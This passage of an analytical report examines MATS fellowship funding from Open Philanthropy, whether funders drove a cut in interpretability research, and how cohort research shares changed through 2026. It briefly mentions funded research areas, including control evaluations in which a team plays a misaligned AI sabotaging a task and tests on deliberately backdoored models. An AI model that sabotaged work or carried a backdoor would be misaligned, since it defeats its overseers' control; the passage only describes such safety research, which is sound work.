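Open Philanthropy's share of the 2024 money is harder to work out. MATS attributes 65% of that year's $6.2 million to it. Another 24% came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handled MATS's finances before MATS became independent. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, lists a $2.6 million award from Open Philanthropy to BERI for MATS in November 2023, so some of BERI's money probably came from Open Philanthropy. If all of it did, Open Philanthropy's share was 89%.

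Open Philanthropy also supported MATS through AI Safety Support, which paid fellows' stipends. The table shows the awards from around the time of the change whose stated purpose is available.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Winter 2023-24 cohort |
| November 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | The MATS program |
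| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | The MATS program |
| June 2024 | MATS | $3,382,029 | Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 cohorts |
| October 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and fellows |
| March 2025 | MATS | $2,321,550 | Extensions for Winter 2024-25 fellows |

### What the grants required

None of these awards reserves money for a research area, which would be the simplest way for a funder to change the mix of subjects. The two awards for extensions come closest, because a funder that pays for fellows to continue can first look at what they are working on. But Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* limits only the number of people, and its *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)* specifies only the cohort.

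Open Philanthropy changed how it described MATS. For the fourth cohort, it wrote that the program offered mentorship in AI alignment. When it funded the Winter 2023-24 cohort, it listed the fields as "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance". The second description came about six months before MATS promised to support more governance mentors, so it could look like an early request for governance.

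The wording is more likely a stock description. Open Philanthropy added interpretability in the same phrase and was still using the phrase in March 2025, after interpretability's share at MATS had fallen to 23%. The phrase also leaves out control and evaluations, the areas MATS said it wanted to expand.

The June 2024 award suggests that Open Philanthropy trusted the organizers to choose mentors. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* covers two cohorts, the second starting in January 2025. MATS had not yet formed its planned advisory board, so Open Philanthropy had probably committed money to the winter cohort before anyone knew who its mentors would be.

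Open Philanthropy also paid for programs with very different mixes of fields. It lists its grant for ERA's 2025 fellowships under the same heading as its MATS grants, "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". ERA gives about two thirds of its places to governance, compared with about a tenth at MATS. Open Philanthropy has also supported ARENA, the London engineering course, through a grant to the AI company Conjecture.

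These grants are good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not impose one mix of research areas on every program, but it could still have preferred a certain mix for MATS. A funder that supports several fellowships might want one to specialize in governance and another in control, much as MATS's organizers want mentors whose work is complementary.

### When the budget depends on the mentors

In a December 2023 comment, Kidd wrote that MATS's choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned" on its funders' preferences, which MATS largely endorsed. Rocket and colleagues described how this could happen in a retrospective published five months later. They wrote that the size of the budget depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for that round's mentors.

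A funder can lead a fellowship to reduce interpretability's share without asking it to. Suppose a funder would pay for 60 fellows with the proposed mentors, but for 66 if three control researchers replaced three of the interpretability researchers. An organizer who wants a larger program then has a reason to make the swap, if they can guess the funder's preference.

This incentive was probably weak when MATS planned its first cut. An organizer said in 2024 that funding was not limiting the plans for that summer, so choosing mentors whom funders liked more would not have added many places. MATS may have had enough money because funders already liked its mentors, but in that case they had little reason to push for different ones.

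Kidd's comment also describes a cohort chosen before the cut. By December 2023, MATS had already selected the mentors for Winter 2023-24, when 44% of fellows' research was on interpretability. If funders' preferences shaped that selection, they were compatible with a very large interpretability share. For funders to have caused the cut, either their preferences must have changed in the next few months, or the organizers must have learned that their earlier guess about those preferences was wrong. The comment is evidence that funders had influence in general, but Kidd doesn't say which subjects they favored.

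#### Kidd's later account

Kidd gave a fuller account to Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety. He said that in MATS's early days, when the program was small and unproven, its grant managers at Open Philanthropy were more skeptical and discussed with the organizers what kinds of research the funder wanted to support. But for at least the last two and a half years, he said, MATS had been "sort of a re-granter". It chose mentors without consulting Coefficient Giving, which trusted its process.

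Kidd's *Talks & Presentations* dates the episode to February 1, 2026, so the period he described began in about August 2023 or earlier. By his account, MATS had stopped consulting Open Philanthropy about mentors several months before he wrote that MATS's choices were somewhat conditioned on funders' preferences.

Both statements can be true if the organizers were anticipating what funders would like. Kidd may also have had other funders in mind in 2023, or have misremembered when the consultations ended. MATS later suggested that its funders had a larger role than Kidd's account implies. In a comparison with peer review, it likened both the funders and its own team to editors.

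Kidd told Haimes that some other funders had been more selective than Coefficient Giving about the research they wanted MATS to support. He named Longview Philanthropy and, less certainly, the Navigation Fund. He said they try to fill gaps left by Coefficient Giving, which are very hard to find. This is his clearest statement about funders' preferences for particular research, but it concerns funders who contributed less money. MATS's list names neither of them, and all funders other than Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together gave 4% of the cash in 2025, equivalent to about three fellows in a cohort of 80.

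The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, gave MATS $68,294 in January 2025. That amount might help keep one mentor in that field in the program, but it could hardly have shifted places from interpretability to control.

### Borrowing the funder's experts

Kidd told Haimes that he had tried very hard, from the beginning, to understand how Open Philanthropy made funding decisions. He wanted to replicate its method and "build a better prioritization apparatus for the goals they want". To do this, MATS assembled a committee of the experts whom Open Philanthropy consulted, or would have consulted, and chose its mentors based on their advice. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving liked the system and gave MATS more money over time.

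Haimes called this a possible red flag, because MATS seemed to be choosing mentors according to what would get it funded. Kidd answered "not at all", saying that MATS makes its own decisions and that Coefficient Giving trusts them.

This answers the charge that the funder picks the mentors, but the funder could still have a subtler influence. If MATS consults the same experts as its funder and works toward the same goals, it will usually reach conclusions the funder likes without the funder needing to intervene. Kidd also presented the system as one of the main reasons MATS survived when many other projects from 2022 did not, so he clearly knew that it helped with funding.

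The organizers also had a reason to consult experts that didn't depend on funders' expectations. Kidd recalled that, for the second MATS program, he mostly picked mentors whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same office. Once the program had 30 participants and funding for 60, this seemed to him an arbitrary way to decide the future of AI safety. He worried about "founder effects", meaning that the subjects a field emphasizes early on can shape it for a long time.

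Grantmakers could also influence the ratings directly, because some of MATS's advisors came from grantmaking organizations. With about four ratings per applicant, one unenthusiastic grantmaker could make a certain place doubtful. The organizers would also learn from the rating that a possible funder was unimpressed. But half of the advisors worked on interpretability, so grantmakers probably don't account for most of interpretability's low acceptance rate.

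The shared experts also affect programs other than MATS. Kidd said that for the last two or three years he had referred good mentors whom MATS could not take, 100 or more by his estimate, to as many other programs as he could find. A program that recruits these mentors benefits from the work of MATS's advisors but also inherits some of their preferences. Several fellowships could therefore shift in the same direction without any funder asking them to.

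### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research

Funders can also change what mentors work on in their own jobs. A mentor who wins a grant to study control will probably offer fellows control projects. Open Philanthropy said in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) that it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. That is twice what Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave MATS in 2025, and some of it could go to people who supervise fellows. The grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for a single project, a new professor's laboratory or a new organization.

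Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in five groups. It marked eight as favorites and warned that it would be hard to persuade it to fund work in three others.

| Group | Areas | Favorites | Areas with a high bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehavior in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
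| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Seven of the 21 areas, or a third, come under model transparency. The group doesn't quite match interpretability, because one of its areas is about training small models to do more of their reasoning in writing. But an area in another group uses a model's activations to estimate how often the model will do something rare and harmful, so a stricter count of work on model internals would also come to about a third.

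Open Philanthropy's favorites include only one of the seven transparency areas, but four of the five in adversarial machine learning. One of those four is control evaluations, in which one team acts as a misaligned AI trying to sabotage a task and another tries to get useful work done safely. Another is tests on models with deliberately planted backdoors, a kind of model organism. The work Open Philanthropy favored in 2025 was thus similar to the work MATS had already moved toward.

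#### A broader view of interpretability

Open Philanthropy remained interested in interpretability as a whole. It said it wanted to fund everything from "useful kludges" to new ideas for making models more transparent. In its detailed guide to the call, Open Philanthropy (2025) even invited people to completely reverse-engineer a wider range of small artificial networks, which is some of the field's least immediately useful work.

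But it set a demanding test for researchers who wanted to apply interpretability to a real task. They had to compare their methods with the best available methods that don't look inside the model. As an example of why, the guide cites Durmus and colleagues, who tried to reduce a model's bias by adjusting SAE features and found that this worked no better than careful prompting. People who proposed to monitor activations with probes likewise had to compare the probes with strong alternatives, such as a language model trained on the same examples. A probe that did worse than the alternative could still count as useful if combining the two improved the result.

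Open Philanthropy called SAEs and related methods a "significant breakthrough" but also listed their problems, including large reconstruction errors that seemed to be persisting. It wanted researchers to find substantially different methods. A well-argued improvement to an SAE could still qualify, but was less likely to win funding than a new approach. The funding call gave people who had been designing SAE variants a reason to change projects. It also gave interpretability researchers in general a wider choice, though Open Philanthropy held those who promised practical benefits to a higher standard.

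The areas with a high bar included designing new models that are easier to interpret. Open Philanthropy said that the idea's appeal had historically exceeded its chances of success, and that its staff might be unable to recognize a good proposal. It also acknowledged that the whole list was biased toward areas its grant evaluators knew. The stars are therefore better evidence of what those evaluators wanted to fund than of what Open Philanthropy thought most important.

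The one-third share given to transparency also overstates interpretability's place in Open Philanthropy's plans, because the funder ran separate funding calls for governance and for better capability evaluations. Training and mentorship programs could apply to the governance call, so organizers could ask for money specifically to add governance places.

#### Too late for the first cuts

Open Philanthropy closed applications for its technical call on April 15, 2025, and aimed to decide on each proposal within about two months. A researcher who changed direction to win a grant could hardly have offered fellows the resulting project before the second half of 2025. MATS had planned its first cut to interpretability's share and chosen its Winter 2024-25 mentors well before then.

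Open Philanthropy's evaluators for the technical call may well have held the same opinions a year earlier, and could have mentioned them to MATS. But they may not have agreed with the staff who fund MATS. Kidd told Haimes that Coefficient Giving's teams have very different mandates. The call is therefore useful evidence about pressure on later cohorts, but much weaker evidence about why the change began.

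### Programs that an AI company pays for

The Anthropic Fellows Program differs because Anthropic both funds and organizes it. If Anthropic wanted more control projects, it could assign the work to its own staff, whereas Open Philanthropy would have to interest the organizers of an independent program, who would then have to find willing mentors. There is also no outside grant to inspect and no separate organizer's account to compare with the funder's.

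Anthropic's program also does little to explain the change that began in 2024, because its first fellows started in early 2025.

AI companies also influence MATS, mostly through the people they employ. Nanda mentors at MATS while working for Google DeepMind, so Google in effect contributes some of his time. When his team deprioritized SAE research in March 2025, his fellows' projects changed too. This influence doesn't appear in lists of donations, but it may matter more than the companies' gifts.

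Those gifts are mostly free use of the companies' models. MATS values Anthropic's credits in late 2024 at $35,000 and Google's award in November 2025 at $100,000. Such credits usually let researchers send questions to a model and read its answers but not see its activations, so they are more useful for evaluations and control than for interpretability. Google's award equals about half a percent of the cash MATS received that year, so it can have pushed fellows only slightly toward evaluations and control.

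### Pressure, agreement or later approval

The documents do not support the claim that funders pushed MATS to cut interpretability. They show that Open Philanthropy had the means to do so, and that its grant managers discussed research subjects with the organizers in the early years. The claim also requires evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to think MATS was doing too much interpretability, and that MATS knew this by early 2024. The claim could still be true, because Open Philanthropy could have told MATS this in a private conversation.

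The funding figures give some support to the opposite possibility, that funders simply followed MATS. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave MATS $20.0 million in 2025, five times the $4.0 million that MATS lists for 2024. But some of the 2024 money took a different route, as Open Philanthropy awarded $3.1 million to AI Safety Support for MATS. Including that award, the increase is a little under threefold. MATS was also growing, and Kidd thinks Open Philanthropy had become much more worried about how soon very capable AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy clearly did not object to the new mix enough to stop funding MATS, but it might have given just as much to a program with the old mix.

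The best-supported explanation is that MATS and Open Philanthropy agreed, largely because they listened to the same people. Kidd's 2023 comment that MATS mostly endorsed its funders' preferences supports this, as does his description of the expert committee. The committee came too late for the Summer 2024 plan, but the organizers were already asking trusted experts what they thought of each prospective mentor, and Kidd says he was trying to reproduce Open Philanthropy's judgments from the start.

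The agreement between MATS and Open Philanthropy is poor evidence that the cut was right, because they relied on overlapping experts and one had set out to imitate the other. Their shared conclusion that interpretability had too many people would be much stronger evidence if they had studied the question separately. A funder that wanted an independent check on MATS's judgment would have to consult people whom MATS does not.

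## How far the make-up of cohorts changed

Interpretability's share of MATS places fell by about half in a year, from 44% in Winter 2023-24 to 23% in Winter 2024-25. By January 2026 it had risen slightly, to about 26%. The number of interpretability fellows changed much less over the whole period, because MATS roughly doubled in size. By summer 2026 there were probably at least as many as before the cut. The organizers had planned to give most of the share taken from interpretability to oversight and control, but by January 2026 oversight and control had almost returned to its own earlier share.

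These comparisons are rough, because the available figures count different things.

| Cohort | What the percentages count | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects that involved the subject | 20% (mechanistic only) | 33% | Not given |
| Winter 2023-24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024 | Fellows' research, as planned that spring | 35% | 17% | 27% |
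| Winter 2024-25 | Fellows, by their mentor's track | 23% | 22% | 31% |
| January 2026 | Mentors or fellows (Kidd did not say which) | 26% | 27% | 18% |

The figures for the first three cohorts come from the organizers' reviews and Kidd's 2024 comments. MATS published the Winter 2024-25 counts in its account of how it chose mentors, and Kidd gave the January 2026 percentages on The Cognitive Revolution.

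Only the planned make-up of the summer 2024 cohort is available, because MATS names the subjects that the finished cohort worked on without giving their shares. Neither a planned nor an actual breakdown is available for summer 2025. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows, 57 mentors and five tracks, but does not give the number of fellows in each track.

### Three percentages for one cohort

Interpretability featured in 52% of the talks at the winter 2023-24 cohort's final symposium, and mechanistic interpretability featured in 37%. Kidd put interpretability at 44% of the cohort's research. The figure for the following winter was 23%, so the fall could be 29, 14 or 21 percentage points, depending on which earlier figure is used.

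The 44% is the best of the three figures for this comparison. The 37% leaves out interpretability work that is not mechanistic, while the Winter 2024-25 track included all of it. The 52% is probably too high, because a talk can feature interpretability when its main subject is something else. Kidd seems to have put each piece of research in one category, as MATS did the following winter, but MATS classified the Winter 2024-25 fellows by their mentor's track, whereas Kidd may have classified the earlier cohort by project.

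All three figures leave out people who trained with MATS but did not get a research place. Nanda trained 20 such people online that winter, and including them would bring interpretability's share to 48 of 83 people, or 58%. His 2025 round also had far more trainees than research places. MATS therefore introduces more newcomers to interpretability than its cohort figures include, although most of them spend only five weeks on it.

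The figures also count each fellow once, however long they stay. Someone who adds a 12-month extension to a 10-week program spends about six times as long doing research at MATS as someone without one. If interpretability fellows received extensions more often than others, their share of the research time would be larger than their share of the cohort. MATS gives an overall acceptance rate for extensions but doesn't break it down by subject.

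### Whether Winter 2023-24 was typical

Interpretability's share was much smaller in Summer 2023, one cohort before it reached 44%. A fifth of that summer's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, compared with 37% of talks the following winter. Projects and talks are similar enough that the difference suggests a large rise in half a year.

The Summer 2023 figure covers only mechanistic interpretability, but a rough adjustment makes it comparable with the later figures. In Winter 2023-24, 52% of talks featured interpretability of any kind, 1.4 times the percentage that featured mechanistic interpretability. If the ratio was the same in Summer 2023, about 28% of that cohort's projects involved interpretability of any kind. The later cohorts' 23% and 26% are close to this, so the fall after 2024 looks partly like a return to an earlier level.

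Evaluations' share moved in the opposite direction to interpretability's, falling and then rising. Evaluations featured in a third of the Summer 2023 projects, 18% of fellows' research the next winter, and 27% by January 2026.

The organizers probably did not plan the rise in interpretability, since they called the subject over-represented as soon as the cohort ended. Turnover among mentors is a likely cause. Nine of the 15 Summer 2023 mentors did not mentor in the winter, when 16 of the 23 mentors were new to MATS. With so few mentors, replacing some of them can change the mix of subjects considerably. Nanda alone supervised 10 of the 28 or so interpretability fellows, and without his stream interpretability's share would have been about 34%.

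MATS halved interpretability's share after Winter 2023-24, but if the comparison starts from Summer 2023, the share rose sharply for one cohort and then fell back. The second description fits the figures at least as well. It also makes the organizers' decision seem less dramatic, because they were correcting one unusual cohort more than abandoning a long-standing commitment to interpretability.

### Checking the fall against the mentors

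Counts of mentors confirm that interpretability's share fell. In the discussion of the organizers' 2024 announcement of their plan, one of that summer's mentors counted 11 mechanistic interpretability mentors out of 39, compared with about 8 out of 23 the winter before. The share fell from about 35% to 28%, even though the number of such mentors rose.

In Winter 2024-25, 7 of MATS's 38 mentors (18%) were interpretability mentors. This count includes all interpretability, while the two earlier counts include only mechanistic interpretability. The fall would be at least as steep if the earlier counts also used the broader definition.

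The earlier mentor count also fits Kidd's 44%. Apart from Nanda's ten fellows, the cohort had 53 fellows for 22 mentors, an average of 2.4 each. If the other seven mechanistic interpretability mentors each had the average number, they supervised about 17 fellows in total. Adding Nanda's ten gives 27, and 44% of the cohort's 63 fellows is about 28.

#### Shard theory and other changes of label

Part of the fall may come from how MATS labeled one line of work. In Winter 2024-25, MATS counted research on "shard theory" under agency. Shard theory is the idea that training gives an AI system many drives, triggered by different situations, rather than a single overall goal. In Summer 2026, the unsigned analysis *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* listed the Team Shard stream under both interpretability and control.

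If four of the ten agency fellows in Winter 2024-25 were doing work that would have counted as interpretability in the later analysis, interpretability's share of that cohort would have been 22 of 77 fellows, or 29%, instead of 23%. The fall from 44% would then have been 15 points instead of 21, and the share would have been slightly above the 26% of January 2026.

The other categories have similar problems. In January 2026 Kidd named Sam Marks, whom other sources describe as an interpretability researcher, among the mentors in oversight and control. He described AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's team as harder to categorize. None of these cohorts has a separate category for model organisms, so the figures can't show whether work on them grew.

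### Where the places went

The 2024 plan would have moved nearly all of interpretability's lost share to oversight and control, and at first this is roughly what happened. Oversight and control rose from 17% to 31% of the program by Winter 2024-25, when it was the largest track, with 24 fellows. Evaluations had 17 fellows, agency 10 and governance 8.

By January 2026, interpretability's share of the research had fallen 18 points from two years earlier. Evaluations had gained nine points, and oversight and control only one. The remaining subjects had grown from about 21% of the research to 31%, with agency at 12%, governance at 10% and security at 9%. The share that interpretability lost had therefore gone about equally to evaluations and to these remaining subjects.

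The new security category explains some of the drop in oversight and control. MATS had no separate security track in Winter 2024-25, and protecting a model from theft or tampering is close to control research. But counting every security place as oversight and control would only bring the January 2026 figure to 27%, still below the earlier 31%.

The low figure may also have been temporary. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts 34 Summer 2026 streams by subject, and 13 of them were in control and oversight, more than in any other area. A mix that changes this much from one cohort to the next probably depends heavily on which mentors are available and how well the advisors rate them.

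Small differences between cohorts therefore deserve little weight. One more interpretability stream with three fellows would have raised the Winter 2024-25 share from 23% to 26%, an increase as large as the entire apparent recovery by January 2026. The fall from 44% is too large to explain this way, since returning to 44% would take nine or ten more such streams.

### Mentors or fellows in January 2026

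Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, suggested that Kidd break the tracks down by number of mentors. Kidd replied with percentages for the "current program" but did not say whether they were shares of mentors or of fellows. The percentages add up to 102%, possibly because of rounding.

It matters whether Kidd was counting mentors or fellows, because interpretability mentors tend to have more fellows. In Winter 2024-25 they had 2.6 each, compared with an average of 2.0 across the program. If his 26% was a share of mentors and that ratio held, interpretability had about 33% of fellows, almost as large a share as the organizers planned for Summer 2024. If it was a share of fellows, interpretability's share had barely changed since the previous winter.

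The governance figures suggest, though not conclusively, that Kidd meant shares of fellows rather than mentors. He put governance at 10% and said its proportion had stayed about the same for two years, give or take a few percent. That fits fellows better, because governance had 10% of fellows but 16% of mentors in Winter 2024-25. However, governance also had about 10% of mentors in Summer 2024, and someone speaking from memory might not have thought of the later 16%.

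Kidd's claim about governance can't be quite right for the full two years under either reading. The Winter 2023-24 program began almost exactly two years before the interview, and its organizers admitted that MATS had neglected governance until then. Governance's share appears to have risen to around 10% in Summer 2024 and stayed there. In Winter 2024-25, that was eight people.

### Share and headcount

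The Summer 2024 plan reduced interpretability's share of fellows but slightly increased their number. In Winter 2023-24, 44% of the 63 fellows, or about 28, worked on interpretability. The summer plan was for 35% of roughly 90 fellows, or about 32. Applicants in interpretability would therefore have had slightly more places open to them, even though the organizers had announced that they were cutting back.

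| Cohort | Fellows | In interpretability | In all other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 28 | 35 |
| Summer 2024 (planned) | About 90 | 32 | 58 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 77 | 18 | 59 |

The real reduction came in Winter 2024-25, when the cohort was smaller than the summer's and interpretability had a smaller share of it. MATS aimed for 80 fellows that winter and accepted 77. Interpretability had ten fewer people than a year earlier, while the other subjects together had 24 more.

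MATS has not published the share of its Summer 2025 fellows who worked on interpretability. If that share was between 23% and 26%, as in the cohorts before and after, then 23 to 25 of the 98 fellows worked on it. A share of 29% would have been needed to match the 28 interpretability fellows of Winter 2023-24.

The size of the cohort Kidd described in January 2026 is uncertain, but it must have been below 120, because MATS called the 120-person Summer 2026 program its largest so far. If Kidd's percentages refer to fellows, the 26% who worked on interpretability were at most 31 people. They would have numbered 28 if the cohort had about 107 fellows.

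The number of interpretability fellows affects whether interpretability teams will find enough trained people to hire, and MATS reduced that number only moderately, mostly for a year or so. Interpretability's share of places shows how MATS used its growth. The share is also the better measure for someone who worries that the program might tilt the whole field toward one kind of research, because the field's make-up depends on how many people join each area relative to the others.

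### Counting under the 2026 tracks

MATS no longer had a separate interpretability track in Summer 2026. It lists Nanda's stream under the Empirical track, along with evaluations and control.

The published track figures are of little use for measuring interpretability's share of places. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 107 of the 126 people who received offers (85%) had ticked Empirical on their application, but that figure would be the same whether all of them went on to study interpretability or none did.

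The tracks don't give reliable figures for governance either, because applicants could tick as many as they liked. The 126 people who received offers had made 186 selections. Twenty had ticked Technical Governance and 17 Policy and Strategy, but some may have ticked both, and some may have gone to a technical mentor. These figures show only which subjects applicants were willing to consider, so they aren't evidence that governance had grown well beyond a tenth of the program.

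Sorting the streams by subject is a better method, but it requires many judgment calls. The descriptions in MATS's *Summer 2026* illustrate the difficulty:

- Arthur Conmy's stream tests interpretability techniques on safety problems and belongs under interpretability by any definition.
- Nanda's stream carries the interpretability label, but his fellows may spend the whole program reading and editing a model's written reasoning.
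- The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Its stream could count as either theory or interpretability.
- The "megastream", a large group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, includes work on model internals among at least six subjects. Its fellows receive their projects only in the second week, so nobody can classify them when they are admitted.

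Between one and four of these streams would count as interpretability, depending on the rule. Under a rule based on MATS's labels, Conmy's and Nanda's would count. If the rule included only streams whose fellows will definitely study how a model works inside, Conmy's and the Alignment Research Center's would count, but Nanda's would not.

Evaluations are just as hard to separate. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* puts three streams that each have several labels under dangerous capability evaluations. One covers biological risk, security and safeguards; another covers evaluations, security and robustness to attack; and the third covers evaluations, control and monitoring. Moving all three elsewhere would reduce that group from 11 streams to 8, the same number as interpretability had.

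For Winter 2024-25, MATS also sorted mentors and fellows by whether their research concerned a model's internals or its external behavior, with a middle group for mentors who fit neither. This classification would still work if the tracks changed. If MATS applied it to every cohort, using each fellow's finished project, the figures would show directly how much interpretability research the program supports.

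### An estimate for Summer 2026

In Summer 2026, interpretability had 8 of the 34 streams open to Empirical applicants in the analysis, which leaves out Nanda's stream. Adding his makes it 9 of 35 (26%), and then removing Team Shard makes it 8 of 34 (24%). Interpretability's share of all streams was lower, because these counts exclude streams outside the Empirical track.

Offers are a better measure of a cohort's make-up, but the analysis does not break them down by subject. It does show that 41 people were ranked by at least one interpretability stream, meaning that the stream listed them as candidates for a place. Among all ranked applicants who had ticked Empirical, 107 of 147, or 73%, received an offer from some stream. If the same share of the 41 did, about 30 of them received offers. Nanda planned to take about eight people in his 2025 round, and if he took the same number again, the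 total would be about 38, or 30% of the 126 offers. Judging from *MATS fellow selection*, those 126 include his fellows.

This is probably too high, because some of the 41 will have taken places in another subject. Team Shard is the clearest case, since the analysis also counts it under control. Team Shard ranked 12 people, according to *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, another of the unsigned analyses. If none of the 12 was on another interpretability stream's list, leaving them out reduces the 41 to 29 people. The same calculation then gives about 21 offers. Adding Nanda's eight brings that to 29 offers, or 23% of the total.

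Even the lower figure may be slightly too high. The 25 streams in that second analysis made 206 rankings, but streams across the whole program ranked only 189 different people. Some candidates must therefore have been on several lists, and a person ranked by both an interpretability stream and an evaluations stream could accept only one place. A share of about a quarter seems the most reasonable guess, close to the one Kidd gave in January.

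On this estimate, 29 to 38 of the people offered places in Summer 2026 were going to work on interpretability, compared with 28 fellows in Winter 2023-24. The number working on other subjects rose from 35 to between 88 and 97. MATS probably restored the number of interpretability places while giving nearly all of its growth to other research. If interpretability had kept its 44% share, it would have had about 55 places.

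These figures describe offers, some of which people may have declined, and depend on data from an analysis with no named author. MATS could replace the estimate with an exact count by publishing the number of fellows in each stream. The autumn cohort, which started in September 2026, has the same problem because its seven tracks do not include interpretability either.

### The other fellowships

The evidence that interpretability's share of places fell is much weaker for fellowships in general than for MATS. The other programs differ in how they are organized, and some have no cohort from before 2024 to compare with.

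The Anthropic Fellows Program is the clearest example of a missing baseline, because its first fellows started in early 2025. Its known projects range from attribution graphs, which are interpretability, to subliminal learning and simulated blackmail, which are not. But these are successful projects, and they don't show what most of the program's 200 or more fellows worked on.

ERA has comparable cohorts, but its tracks do not separate interpretability from other technical safety research. Technical safety fellows made up 30% of the cohort in Summer 2025, 35% in Winter 2026 and 29% in Summer 2026. In cohorts of 24 to 30 people, those differences are one or two places. ERA already gave most of its places to governance, so it is not an example of a program moving away from interpretability during these years.

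Everyone at ARENA takes the same course, so interpretability's share is its fraction of the teaching time. Segerie was pleased that ARENA, like MATS, had diversified what it taught, which suggests that this share fell. But the share can fall without students learning any less interpretability, for example if the course adds a week on evaluations and becomes a week longer.

MATS's figures don't show whether Astra, Pivotal, SPAR and LASR Labs changed in the same way. The best test would be to compare each program's mentors or projects from early 2024 with those from 2026, using the same rule to classify them all. For example, a project could count as interpretability only if its description says that participants will study a model's internals, and a project with two subjects could count as half of each. For LASR Labs, where each team writes a paper, it would be better to count papers than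 supervisors.

Such a test would detect only large changes. In Winter 2024-25, 18% of MATS's mentors but 23% of its fellows worked on interpretability, and 16% of mentors but 10% of fellows worked on governance. Another program's mentor list could therefore shift by five or six points without any change in what its participants do. In a program with ten mentors, replacing one could change a field's share by ten points.

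Other fellowships may have taken in some of the interpretability mentors whom MATS turned down. MATS rejected 17 for Winter 2024-25, and Kidd says he refers good mentors whom MATS cannot take to other programs. The average applicant asked for 2.6 fellows, so if four of the 17 each found that many elsewhere, they would have made up for the drop of ten interpretability fellows at MATS since the previous winter. Goodfire's interpretability fellowship has since added a few more places. The number of newcomers learning interpretability across all programs could therefore have stayed the same or grown, even in the year when MATS trained fewer.
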